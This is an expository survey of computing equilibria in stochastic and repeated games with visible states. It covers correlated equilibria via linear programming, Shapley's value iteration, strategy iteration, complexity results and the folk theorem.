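# Computing equilibria in repeated and stochastic games whose state all players can see

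## Stochastic games with visible states, and what counts as a solution

A stochastic game models several players interacting over many steps. At each step the players see the current state, choose actions and collect rewards. The game then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the players' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and computer scientists often call it a Markov game. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same one-shot game at every step. A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty.

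A solution of such a game is usually an equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show how to find one, and the time a computer needs to find one matters even to economists who never compute one. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) quote Kamal Jain's remark, "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market," and argue that an intractable equilibrium concept is implausible as a model of behaviour.

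### The model

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, write a stochastic game with m players as a tuple

(S, A₁, …, Aₘ, P, r₁, …, rₘ, γ, μ).

The game has a finite set of states S, and each player i has a finite set of actions Aᵢ. When the players choose the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) in state s, player i receives the reward rᵢ(s, a), a number between −1 and 1, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The distribution μ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In general, the players move simultaneously, but in a turn-taking game only one player acts in each state.

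Every player sees the current state and all past states and actions. This is true of chess but not of poker, where each player's hand is part of the state and hidden from the others. Computation is much harder without this restriction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that when each player gets only a private signal of the state, planning over a finite horizon is NEXP-hard even if all the players share one reward, which rules out a fast general algorithm.

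Players who all see the state can still have private information. A mediator, a trusted device that draws actions from a known distribution, may privately recommend an action to each player. Each player knows only their own recommendation when choosing an action, and after the step everyone sees all the actions taken.

Rewards arrive one step at a time, so the model also needs a rule for totalling them. Write r(t) for player i's reward at step t, and E for the expected value. The common rules are

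- finite horizon: E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ], for a game that stops after T steps;
- discounted sum: (1 − γ) · E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … ];
- long-run average: the lower limit, as T grows, of E[ r(1) + … + r(T) ] / T.

The factor 1 − γ only rescales the discounted total, so that a constant reward of 1 gives a total of 1. The average is defined as a lower limit because running averages may not converge.

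These rules can rank the same two options differently. Suppose a player can take 5 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 at every step. The lump sum is better over three steps. The steady stream is better under discounting once γ exceeds 0.8, and it is always better under the long-run average, since no finite stretch of play affects an average over infinite time. A discounted game, unlike one scored by the long-run average, can be cut off after finitely many steps with little loss. Daskalakis and colleagues stop after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and lose at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps.

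### Strategies

A strategy may depend on more or less of what a player has seen.

- A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. It is a map πᵢ : S → Δ(Aᵢ), where Δ(Aᵢ) is the set of probability distributions over the player's actions.
- A time-dependent strategy depends on the state and the step number, so it is a sequence of such maps, πᵢ,₁, πᵢ,₂, and so on. Many papers call it nonstationary Markov.
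- A history-dependent strategy may depend on everything seen so far. It assigns a distribution over actions to each pair of a history (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) and a current state.

Stationary strategies are easy to compute with because, once they are fixed, each player's discounted payoffs solve a system of linear equations. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state example in which every joint action sends play from one state to the other and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under one fixed pair of stationary strategies, the first player expects −0.3 on each visit to state 0 and 1.75 on each visit to state 1. The discounted sums then satisfy V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0), so V(0) = 6.711 and V(1) = 7.789 (or 0.671 and 0.779 after multiplying by 1 − γ).

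Testing whether stationary strategies form an equilibrium is not much harder. If everyone else plays a stationary strategy, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, so some deterministic stationary strategy is a best reply, even among strategies that depend on history. Any difficulty is therefore in finding an equilibrium.

History-dependent strategies are unwieldy by comparison. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of length ten, and a strategy needs an instruction for each. But they let players make threats. Garrido-Merchán notes that stationary players can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a single bit of memory recording whether anyone has defected yet, players can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough.

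### Equilibrium and commitment

Let Vᵢ(π) be player i's expected total when the players follow π. A Nash equilibrium is a profile π = (π₁, …, πₘ) of strategies, each randomised independently of the others, in which no player gains by switching alone:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every player i and every strategy πᵢ′.

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the play of everyone except i.

A correlated equilibrium is a recommendation rule that no player gains by disobeying. Now π is the joint distribution from which the mediator draws, and a deviation is a rule φ that swaps recommended actions for other ones:

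Vᵢ(φ ∘ π) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every player i and every rule φ that changes only i's actions.

In a game with several steps, this definition must also specify whether players receive their recommendations one step at a time or as a whole plan at the start.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to deviate before seeing the recommendation. The deviation is then an ordinary strategy that ignores the mediator, and the condition is

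Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every player i and every strategy πᵢ′,

the Nash inequality again, except that π may be correlated. Daskalakis and colleagues in fact define a Nash equilibrium as a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. All these inequalities can refer to the start of the game alone or to every state from which play might continue; the stricter version carries the label "perfect".

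Commitment changes who has to be satisfied. A leader announces a strategy in advance and cannot go back on it, and a follower responds. The leader solves

maximise V₁(π₁, π₂) over all π₁ and π₂ such that π₂ is a best reply to π₁.

π₁ need not be a best reply to π₂. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, study a version in which the leader can also use the mediator. The problem is to find the best rule for the leader among all step-by-step recommendation rules that the follower has no reason to disobey. Dropping the leader's own incentive constraint can only enlarge the set of allowed rules, so the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium with the same timing.

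### One game solved by a linear program

The game of chicken illustrates these definitions. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare or yield. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, about 4.67. If the row player can commit to daring, the column player yields and the row player, as leader, gets 7.

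For a correlated equilibrium, let x(DY) be the probability that the mediator tells the row player to dare and the column player to yield, and likewise for x(DD), x(YD) and x(YY). Suppose the row player hears "dare". Weighted by probability, obeying earns 0·x(DD) + 7·x(DY), while yielding instead earns 2·x(DD) + 6·x(DY). Obedience pays when x(DY) ≥ 2x(DD). The same comparison for the other recommendation and for the other player completes the list, and the best correlated equilibrium (here, the one with the largest total payoff) solves

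maximise 9x(DY) + 9x(YD) + 12x(YY)

subject to

- x(DY) ≥ 2x(DD) and 2x(YD) ≥ x(YY), so that the row player obeys;
- x(YD) ≥ 2x(DD) and 2x(DY) ≥ x(YY), so that the column player obeys;
- x(DD) + x(DY) + x(YD) + x(YY) = 1, with no probability negative.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and standard methods solve such problems quickly. This one can be solved by hand. Adding the two constraints that contain x(YY) gives x(YY) ≤ x(DY) + x(YD). Since the probabilities sum to 1, x(YY) is at most 1/2, and the objective equals 9 − 9x(DD) + 3x(YY), which cannot exceed 10.5. Setting x(YY) = 1/2, x(DY) = x(YD) = 1/4 and x(DD) = 0 reaches that bound and gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25.

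The incentives hold, though only just. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying against 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" infers that the other yields with probability 2/3. Obeying then earns 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3, and daring earns 7 · 2/3 = 14/3, an exact tie. Any more weight on mutual yielding would tip one of the drivers into daring. (Allowing coarse correlated equilibria would not help here. With two actions per player, ignoring the mediator in favour of a fixed action changes play only when the recommendation was the other action, so the two notions coincide.)

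No Nash equilibrium can produce the mediator's distribution, because drivers in a Nash equilibrium choose independently. If each independently dared a quarter of the time, they would crash with probability 1/16, but they never crash under the mediator's distribution. Requiring independence adds the constraint x(a, b) = y(a) · z(b), which multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

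### Any equilibrium, the best one, or all of them

It is easy to find an equilibrium of chicken, such as one driver daring and the other yielding, but the payoffs vary widely between equilibria. If the mediator recommends a crash with probability 1/5 and each outcome in which only one driver dares with probability 2/5, neither driver gains by disobeying, and each expects 3.6. An algorithm guaranteed only to find a correlated equilibrium could return this one, whose total payoff is 7.2, even though the best correlated equilibrium has a total of 10.5.

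Finding the best equilibrium means maximising some weighted sum of the players' payoffs. A still more ambitious goal is to describe every payoff vector that an equilibrium can achieve. In chicken, the payoff vectors of correlated equilibria form a quadrilateral with corners (7, 2), (5.25, 5.25), (2, 7) and (3.6, 3.6). When the set of payoff vectors is convex, as it is here, solving the maximisation problem for every choice of weights traces out its boundary.

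These tasks differ more in multi-step games. Garrido-Merchán observes that if the players in a repeated game are patient, nearly every payoff vector is an equilibrium payoff as long as it gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. We therefore learn very little about the outcome from a report that an algorithm reached an equilibrium.

### What counts as efficient

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every possibility usually takes longer than that. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. NP is the class of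 problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow, like most researchers, believes that none exists.

NP-hardness suits questions that may have no solution. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so researchers use a different class, PPAD, to describe how hard it is to find one. PPAD is defined by a problem about a network of one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and at most one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist because a finite line has two. The input is a short program that computes the links, so the network may have exponentially many points, and following the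 line may take exponentially long. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though the evidence is weaker than for NP-hard problems.

More precise results about running time depend on a stronger assumption, PPAD-ETH, that finding the other end takes close to exponential time in the size of the program. It is named after the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption about satisfying logical formulas. Two preprints from 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report algorithms fast enough to refute that hypothesis. PPAD-ETH has not yet been refuted. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms save only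 polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allowed. Another OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which implies that finding a Nash equilibrium in certain many-player games is PPAD-hard even if a small fixed share of the players may be far from their best replies. Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume this conjecture for one of their theorems on stochastic games.

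How hard an equilibrium is to compute depends on how exact the answer must be. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For two players with rational payoffs, finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. With three players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, and the problem is complete for FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. FIXP is the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations.

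Allowing approximate equilibria makes the problem only somewhat easier. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Deng and colleagues report that polynomial-time algorithms for two players now reach an ε of about 0.31, so a player may still be able to gain almost a third of the payoff range by changing strategy. If ε must shrink as one over a power of the input size, the problem is again PPAD-complete. They prove that, if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players, depending on ε, for which no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

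An approximation algorithm may need time polynomial in 1/ε or only in log(1/ε). For an error of 2⁻⁵⁰, 1/ε is about 10¹⁵ and log₂(1/ε) is 50. An approximately best equilibrium involves two separate errors. It is (ε, δ)-optimal if its value is within ε of the best exact equilibrium's and no player can gain more than δ by deviating. In chicken, if each driver tolerates a possible gain of 0.1 from disobeying, the mediator can raise x(YY) to 0.55 and give each an expected payoff of 5.325, more than any exact equilibrium with equal payoffs.

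The complexity of solving one-shot games is almost fully understood when their payoff tables are written out in full. The linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, or the best one if an objective is added. For two players with k actions each, it has k² unknowns and 2k(k − 1) obedience constraints. Linear programming also finds an optimal commitment against a single follower in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that either correlation or commitment is enough to make the problem tractable in one-shot games.

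### Input size: graphs and trees

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of its input can still be impractical if the input is very long. A payoff table has a row for every combination of actions, so the table for ten players with five actions each has 9,765,625 rows. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden therefore studied games with short descriptions, such as those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. They found a polynomial-time algorithm that computes a correlated equilibrium in a broad range of such games, and proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in many of them.

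Multi-step games have the same problem even with two players. The linear program becomes too large if each complete plan is treated as a single action, because a player with two actions in each of 50 states has 2⁵⁰ deterministic stationary plans, and far more that depend on history. There is also no general method for games with so many strategies. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when linear inequalities describe the strategy sets. Any fast algorithm for stochastic games has to use the way play moves from state to state.

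The way a game unfolds can be written down as a graph of states or as a tree of move sequences. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of Nim. There are k matches on a table, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever removes the last match wins. Only the number of matches left and whose turn it is matter for the rest of the game, so a graph with about 2k states describes it completely. A game tree has a separate node for every sequence of moves that could have led to a position, so its size grows exponentially in k. With 50 matches, the graph has about a hundred states, while the tree has more than 20 billion complete plays. One backward pass over the graph solves the game, showing that the player to move loses exactly when the number of matches left is a multiple of three.

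Much of the earlier work on correlation and commitment in multi-step games takes the game tree as input, whereas stochastic games are normally given as graphs. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree may be exponential in the size of the graph, and the tree is infinite if the game never ends. A finite-horizon game whose states can recur can still be written as an acyclic graph by adding the step number to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most the horizon T.

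A history-dependent strategy has an instruction for each node of the game tree, so printing one in full can take exponential time, even if an algorithm finds its value quickly. An efficient algorithm on the graph therefore has to return something more compact, such as a procedure that computes each recommendation when play reaches that node.

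## Two-player zero-sum games: computing the value and the harshest punishment

Many equilibria of multi-step games rest on threats. A player keeps to a plan because the others would punish a deviation, and the plan holds only if the punishment costs more than the deviation earns. What a threat can achieve therefore depends on how low the others can push a player's payoff if they stop caring about their own. Player i's punishment value in state s is

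pᵢ(s) = min over the others' joint strategies of [ max over i's strategies of i's expected total from s ].

In chicken, a driver's punishment value is 2. The other driver dares for certain, and the best reply is to yield.

The formula doesn't include any other player's reward. Punishing player i is therefore a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even if the original game is not. Player i maximises, and the other players act as a single minimising player who picks a combination of actions at each step. With three or more players, this assumes that the punishers can coordinate their random choices without player i seeing the result. If they have to randomise independently, they may be unable to push the payoff as low, and the calculation involves the same products of unknowns that make Nash equilibria hard to compute.

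A deviation can happen in any state, so the punishers need the value of every state and a strategy that enforces it.

### Shapley's value iteration

Shapley's 1953 paper solved the discounted case. Suppose the players already knew the value v(s′) of continuing from each state s′. Then the current step in state s would be a one-shot zero-sum game with the payoff matrix

M(s, v)[a, b] = r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

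where a is the maximiser's action, b is the minimiser's, and the sum runs over the next states s′. (It is simpler here to leave out the factor 1 − γ that rescales discounted totals.) By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such matrix has a value, written val, which the maximiser can guarantee and the minimiser can hold the maximiser to. A linear program finds it:

maximise w subject to Σ x(a) M[a, b] ≥ w for every b, with x a probability distribution over the maximiser's actions.

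Nobody knows v at the start, so value iteration begins with the guess v₀ = 0 and improves it. Each round solves the matrix game at every state and replaces the state's value with the result:

vₖ₊₁(s) = val M(s, vₖ).

After k rounds, vₖ(s) is exactly the value of a game that stops after k steps.

Here is a game with a single state and γ = 1/2. The entries are the payments to the row player.

| | Left | Right |
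|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, and the game ends | 0, and the game ends |
| Down | 0, and the game ends | 1, and the game continues |

If continuing is worth v, the matrix has 1 and 1 + v/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix with positive numbers c and d on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value cd/(c + d), so each round replaces v with (2 + v)/(4 + v). Starting from 0, the values are 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610. The limit satisfies v = (2 + v)/(4 + v), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616. In this example, each player's optimal strategy also chooses the first action with probability v.

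The method converges in every discounted game. If every entry of a matrix goes up by c, its value goes up by c, and raising only some entries never lowers the value. Two matrices that differ by at most d in every entry therefore have values that differ by at most d. Now take two guesses, v and w, that differ by at most d in every state. The corresponding entries of M(s, v) and M(s, w) differ by γ times an average of the differences between v and w, so by at most γd. Write T for one full round and ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states. Then

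‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ ‖v − w‖.

A map with this property is a contraction. Repeating it leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point v\*, the vector of true values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ) in size, so the error after k rounds starting from 0 is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). Since ln(1/γ) ≥ 1 − γ, the error is at most ε once

k ≥ ln( 1 / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / (1 − γ).

For ε = 0.01, that is 70 rounds when γ = 0.9 and about 11,500 when γ = 0.999. The bound can be pessimistic. In the example, it guarantees only that the error halves each round, but the error falls by a factor of about ten. This is because the game continues under optimal play only if the players choose Down and Right, which happens with probability about 0.19, and multiplying this by the bound's factor of one half gives about 0.096.

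The fixed point v\* also gives optimal strategies. Suppose the maximiser plays the optimal mixture for M(s, v\*) on every visit to s. Whatever the opponent does, the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least v\*(s). Adding these inequalities over all steps, with the discount weights, cancels the intermediate values and shows that the expected total discounted reward from s is at least v\*(s), even against an opponent whose play depends on the whole history. The same argument works for the minimiser, so both players have optimal stationary strategies, and a punishment needs only one probability distribution per state. If the computed values are off by at most δ, the strategy computed from them falls short of the optimum by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ).

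The example's value contains √17, even though all the numbers in its description are rational. No algorithm can write that value as a fraction, so for games with simultaneous moves we call an algorithm efficient if it reaches error ε in time polynomial in log(1/ε). Value iteration does this if γ is fixed. Any larger calculation that uses punishment values has to tolerate a small error in them.

### Turn-taking games

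If only one player acts in each state, the matrix shrinks to a single row or column and its value is just the best entry. The values then satisfy

- v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] where the maximiser acts;
- v(s) = min over a of the same expression where the minimiser acts.

Each player has an optimal strategy that is stationary and deterministic. Once both players fix such strategies, the values solve a system of linear equations. The values are therefore rational if the input is rational, so it is reasonable to ask for an exact answer.

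With a finite horizon of T steps, backward induction sets the value of every state to 0 when no steps remain, then computes the values with one step left, then with two, and so on up to T. Each stage takes one maximum or minimum per state. The best action in a state may change as the deadline approaches, so the strategies depend on how many steps remain.

An infinite game has no last step to start from. Value iteration gets close to the answer, while strategy iteration reaches it exactly by moving from one deterministic strategy to a better one. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, describes the general scheme. In the version that changes all states at once, it runs as follows:

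1. Choose any deterministic stationary strategy σ for the maximiser.
2. Compute the minimiser's best reply to σ, which is a Markov decision process, and the resulting values v^σ.
3. In each of the maximiser's states, look for the action with the highest r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) v^σ(s′), and switch to it if it beats the current one.
4. Stop if no action beats the current one anywhere. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new strategy.

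Suppose the discount factor γ is 1/2 and the game has two states. In state 1, the maximiser can stop and receive 3, or go to state 2 with no payment. In state 2, the minimiser can pay 2 to end the game, or pay 1 and return to state 1. The maximiser begins with "go". The minimiser's best reply is to return, which gives values of 2/3 in state 1 and 4/3 in state 2. Stopping is worth 3, so the maximiser switches to it. Returning would now cost the minimiser 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, so the minimiser ends the game for 2 instead. Going to state 2 is then worth only 1 to the maximiser, who therefore has no reason to switch back, and the algorithm terminates with values of 3 in state 1 and 2 in state 2.

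A switch raises the value of the state where it happens and never lowers the value of any other state. The algorithm therefore cannot return to an earlier strategy, and it must finish because there are finitely many strategies. This argument doesn't rule out exponentially many rounds. In 2013, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the rewards have.

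The reason is that strategy iteration permanently discards actions at a steady rate. Define an action's shortfall as the loss from taking it once and then playing optimally:

g(a) = v\*(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′) ].

Let D(σ) be the largest difference between v\* and v^σ over all states. If σ uses an action a with shortfall g(a) in some state, an optimal opponent makes the maximiser lose at least g(a) in that state, so g(a) ≤ D(σ). If G is the largest shortfall among σ's actions, the maximiser loses at most G per step, so D(σ) ≤ G/(1 − γ).

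Each round of strategy iteration improves the values at least as much as a round of value iteration, so it multiplies D by at most γ. After k rounds, every action still in use has a shortfall of at most γᵏG/(1 − γ). Once γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, which takes 22 rounds for γ = 0.9, this bound is below G, so the worst action of the original strategy is never used again. Each such block of rounds eliminates at least one action. With m actions there are at most m blocks, so the total is roughly m · ln(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) rounds.

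### Discount factors close to 1

That bound grows like 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.999, each block takes about 6,900 rounds. Each additional 9 in γ adds one digit to the input but multiplies the bound by more than ten, so if γ is part of the input, the bound is exponential in the number of digits of γ. In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick noted in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that nobody knew how to find the values of a turn-taking discounted game in polynomial time when γ is part of the input.

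This difficulty doesn't arise with one player, because a linear program works for every γ below 1. It minimises the sum of all v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a. The program doesn't extend to two players, because the minimiser's states would need the opposite inequality, and minimising the sum would then pull their values below the correct ones.

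Strategy iteration can be slow when γ is near 1, even without an opponent. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a 2026 result that the version with simultaneous switches can take exponentially many rounds in one-player games with no randomness. The simplex method, which makes one switch at a time, avoids this if it always picks the switch that looks most profitable. Post and Ye proved that it then needs only O(n³m² log² n) switches on the same class of games, where n is the number of states.

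Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, from the early 1990s, have no discounting. The maximiser controls some states, the minimiser controls others, and chance decides the move in the rest. The maximiser tries to reach a target state and the minimiser tries to prevent it, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching the target from there under optimal play.

Discounted turn-taking games are a special case of simple stochastic games. To convert one, we rescale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and make the game stop with probability 1 − γ after each action. If it stops, play moves to the target with probability r, the rescaled reward for that action, and to a dead end otherwise. The probability of stopping right after step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so the total probability of reaching the target is (1 − γ) · E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … ], the rescaled discounted sum. Discounting therefore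 makes the game likely to stop soon, which simple stochastic games don't guarantee in general.

Without it, value iteration can be extremely slow. Suppose play reaches the target only after 30 heads in a row, and every tail sends it back to the start. Play eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but the expected wait is more than two billion flips. After 200 million rounds, value iteration from 0 still puts the starting state's value below 0.1. Strategy iteration avoids this delay because it solves the linear equations directly, but this does not give a polynomial bound on its number of rounds.

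Nevertheless, these games are probably not NP-hard. Suppose we ask whether the maximiser can reach the target with probability at least 1/2. An optimal deterministic stationary strategy for the maximiser proves a "yes" answer, because once it is fixed, only the minimiser has choices left, and a linear program finds the best reply. An optimal strategy for the minimiser proves a "no" answer in the same way. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. If it were NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

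*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) lists several games that reduce to simple stochastic games, including discounted games, mean-payoff games and parity games, with or without chance moves. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would solve them all. In a parity game, each state has a number, and the winner depends on whether the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd.

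A mean-payoff game has no chance moves, and players care about the long-run average reward. When both use deterministic stationary strategies, play ends up repeating a cycle forever, so the outcome is the average reward around that cycle. In these games, knowing a punishment value does little to help a player carry out the punishment. In a discounted game, a player who knows the values of all the states can find an optimal strategy in linear time by choosing the best action in each state. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding an optimal strategy from the values in a mean-payoff game is as hard as solving the game without them, up to polynomial factors. The values do not determine which action is right because no single reward affects an infinite average, and several actions may lead to states of equal value.

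The task is just as hard if one player's optimal strategy is also known. A best reply to that strategy can be computed in polynomial time, but it need not be optimal. Dorfman and Zwick give a game with one state for each player. Each player can stay put forever for an average of 0 or move to the other's state, and going back and forth gives a negative average. If the minimiser stays put, the maximiser loses nothing by moving there. But if the minimiser also moves, the maximiser gets a negative average, when staying put would have guaranteed 0. A punisher who planned only against the opponent's expected behaviour could make the same mistake.

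### Faster algorithms and easier cases

For decades, the best general bounds came from randomised versions of strategy iteration. The Random-Action-Removal algorithm starts with any strategy for one player, deletes a random action that the strategy does not use, and solves the smaller game recursively. If switching to the deleted action would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the switch and starts again from the improved strategy.

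Zwick proved in July 2026 that turn-taking games, with or without discounting or chance moves, can be solved in subexponential time, e^O(√(n ln(m/n))). Here n is the number of states one player controls, and m is the total number of actions available to that player across those states. With two actions in every state, the expected number of improvement steps is at most about e^(2√n). For n = 100 that is about 485 million steps, while the player has about 10³⁰ deterministic stationary strategies.

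Faster algorithms appeared within months. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, 2026, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A quasipolynomial algorithm takes at most about n^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c, where n is now the size of the input. This bound eventually grows more slowly than e^√n but faster than any fixed power of n. Researchers had known a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games since 2017, but its techniques had not given significant improvements for mean-payoff games. In a note added after OpenAI's announcement, Dorfman and Zwick point out that the new algorithm for mean-payoff games does not yet run in polynomial time. As of October 2026, it was still unknown whether mean-payoff games, and the simple stochastic games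 to which they reduce, have polynomial-time algorithms.

Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI settled two old questions about linear programming in late November. One of the results is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs. Any discounted game with one player can be solved as a linear program, so we can now compute a best reply in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor. The result does not extend as directly to two-player games, because there is no known way to write them as linear programs of polynomial size. Such a formulation would already have given a polynomial-time algorithm for these games, since linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms for decades.

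The other result refutes the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which proposed a polynomial limit on the number of edges needed to get from any corner of a polytope to any other. The refutation rules out a polynomial-time simplex method for general linear programs if the method only moves from corner to corner. It is no obstacle to strategy iteration, because two deterministic strategies differ in at most n states, so at most n switches lead from one to the other. The difficulty is finding a short route without knowing the final strategy in advance.

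Strategy iteration usually works very well in practice, and smoothed analysis offers an explanation for games without chance moves. In Asadi and colleagues' model, an adversary picks the graph, the discount factor and rewards between −1 and 1, and then independent random noise changes each reward slightly. They proved that a variant of strategy iteration, which restarts along a schedule of discount-factor thresholds of the form 1 − e⁻ᵏ, solves the resulting game in expected polynomial time. The bound covers discounted and mean-payoff games. It depends on the noise through its maximum density φ, which is about 40 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and grows as the noise shrinks.

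Earlier work covered only games in which every state has the same value, and showed only that the running time is polynomial with high probability. This is weaker than a polynomial average running time, because rare bad cases could take long enough to make the average exponential. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, independently studied the same problem on general graphs.

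These results do not give a fast algorithm for every input. One could add noise to a hard mean-payoff game and solve the noisy version, but keeping the error to ε would require noise of about size ε, and the running time would grow polynomially in 1/ε. Older algorithms already achieve this, since their running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards rather than in their number of digits. Asadi and colleagues also cite a superpolynomial lower bound on the smoothed running time of strategy iteration for Markov decision processes, which rules out extending their theorem to stochastic games. That bound applies only to strategy iteration, since linear programming solves Markov decision processes in polynomial time.

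Games on some graphs are easy to solve for every discount factor below 1. Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, study turn-taking games without chance moves in which no cycle contains actions of both players, so play can't pass back and forth between them forever. If a game is known to have this form, an algorithm can divide the graph into regions that play never re-enters after leaving, and solve them from last to first. Only one player has a real decision in each region, so every subproblem is a one-player game, and the total is O(n³m² log² n) switches. They also proved that ordinary strategy iteration, which doesn't use this structure, needs at most O(n⁶m⁴ log⁴ n) switches. They give chess and Go as examples, with forbidden repetitions in Go treated as final states, but n in those games is the number of positions, which is astronomically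 large.

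## Repeated games: equilibria held in place by threats

A repeated game has only one state, so each player i has a single punishment value pᵢ. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it, uses these values to describe the equilibria of repeated games scored by the long-run average. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it using two conditions on a payoff vector x:

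- x is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff vectors in the table, so that xᵢ = Σ q(a) rᵢ(a) for some probabilities q(a) over the joint actions a;
- x is enforceable if xᵢ ≥ pᵢ for every player i.

Every vector that meets both conditions is the payoff vector of some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, no equilibrium gives player i less than pᵢ, because the player could choose a best reply at every step to what the others are about to do.

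The proof constructs the equilibrium, so it doubles as an algorithm:

1. For each player i, compute pᵢ and a strategy for the others that holds i to it.
2. Choose probabilities q(a) whose payoff vector x is enforceable.
3. Write these probabilities as fractions with a common denominator N, and build a cycle of N steps in which each joint action a appears N · q(a) times.
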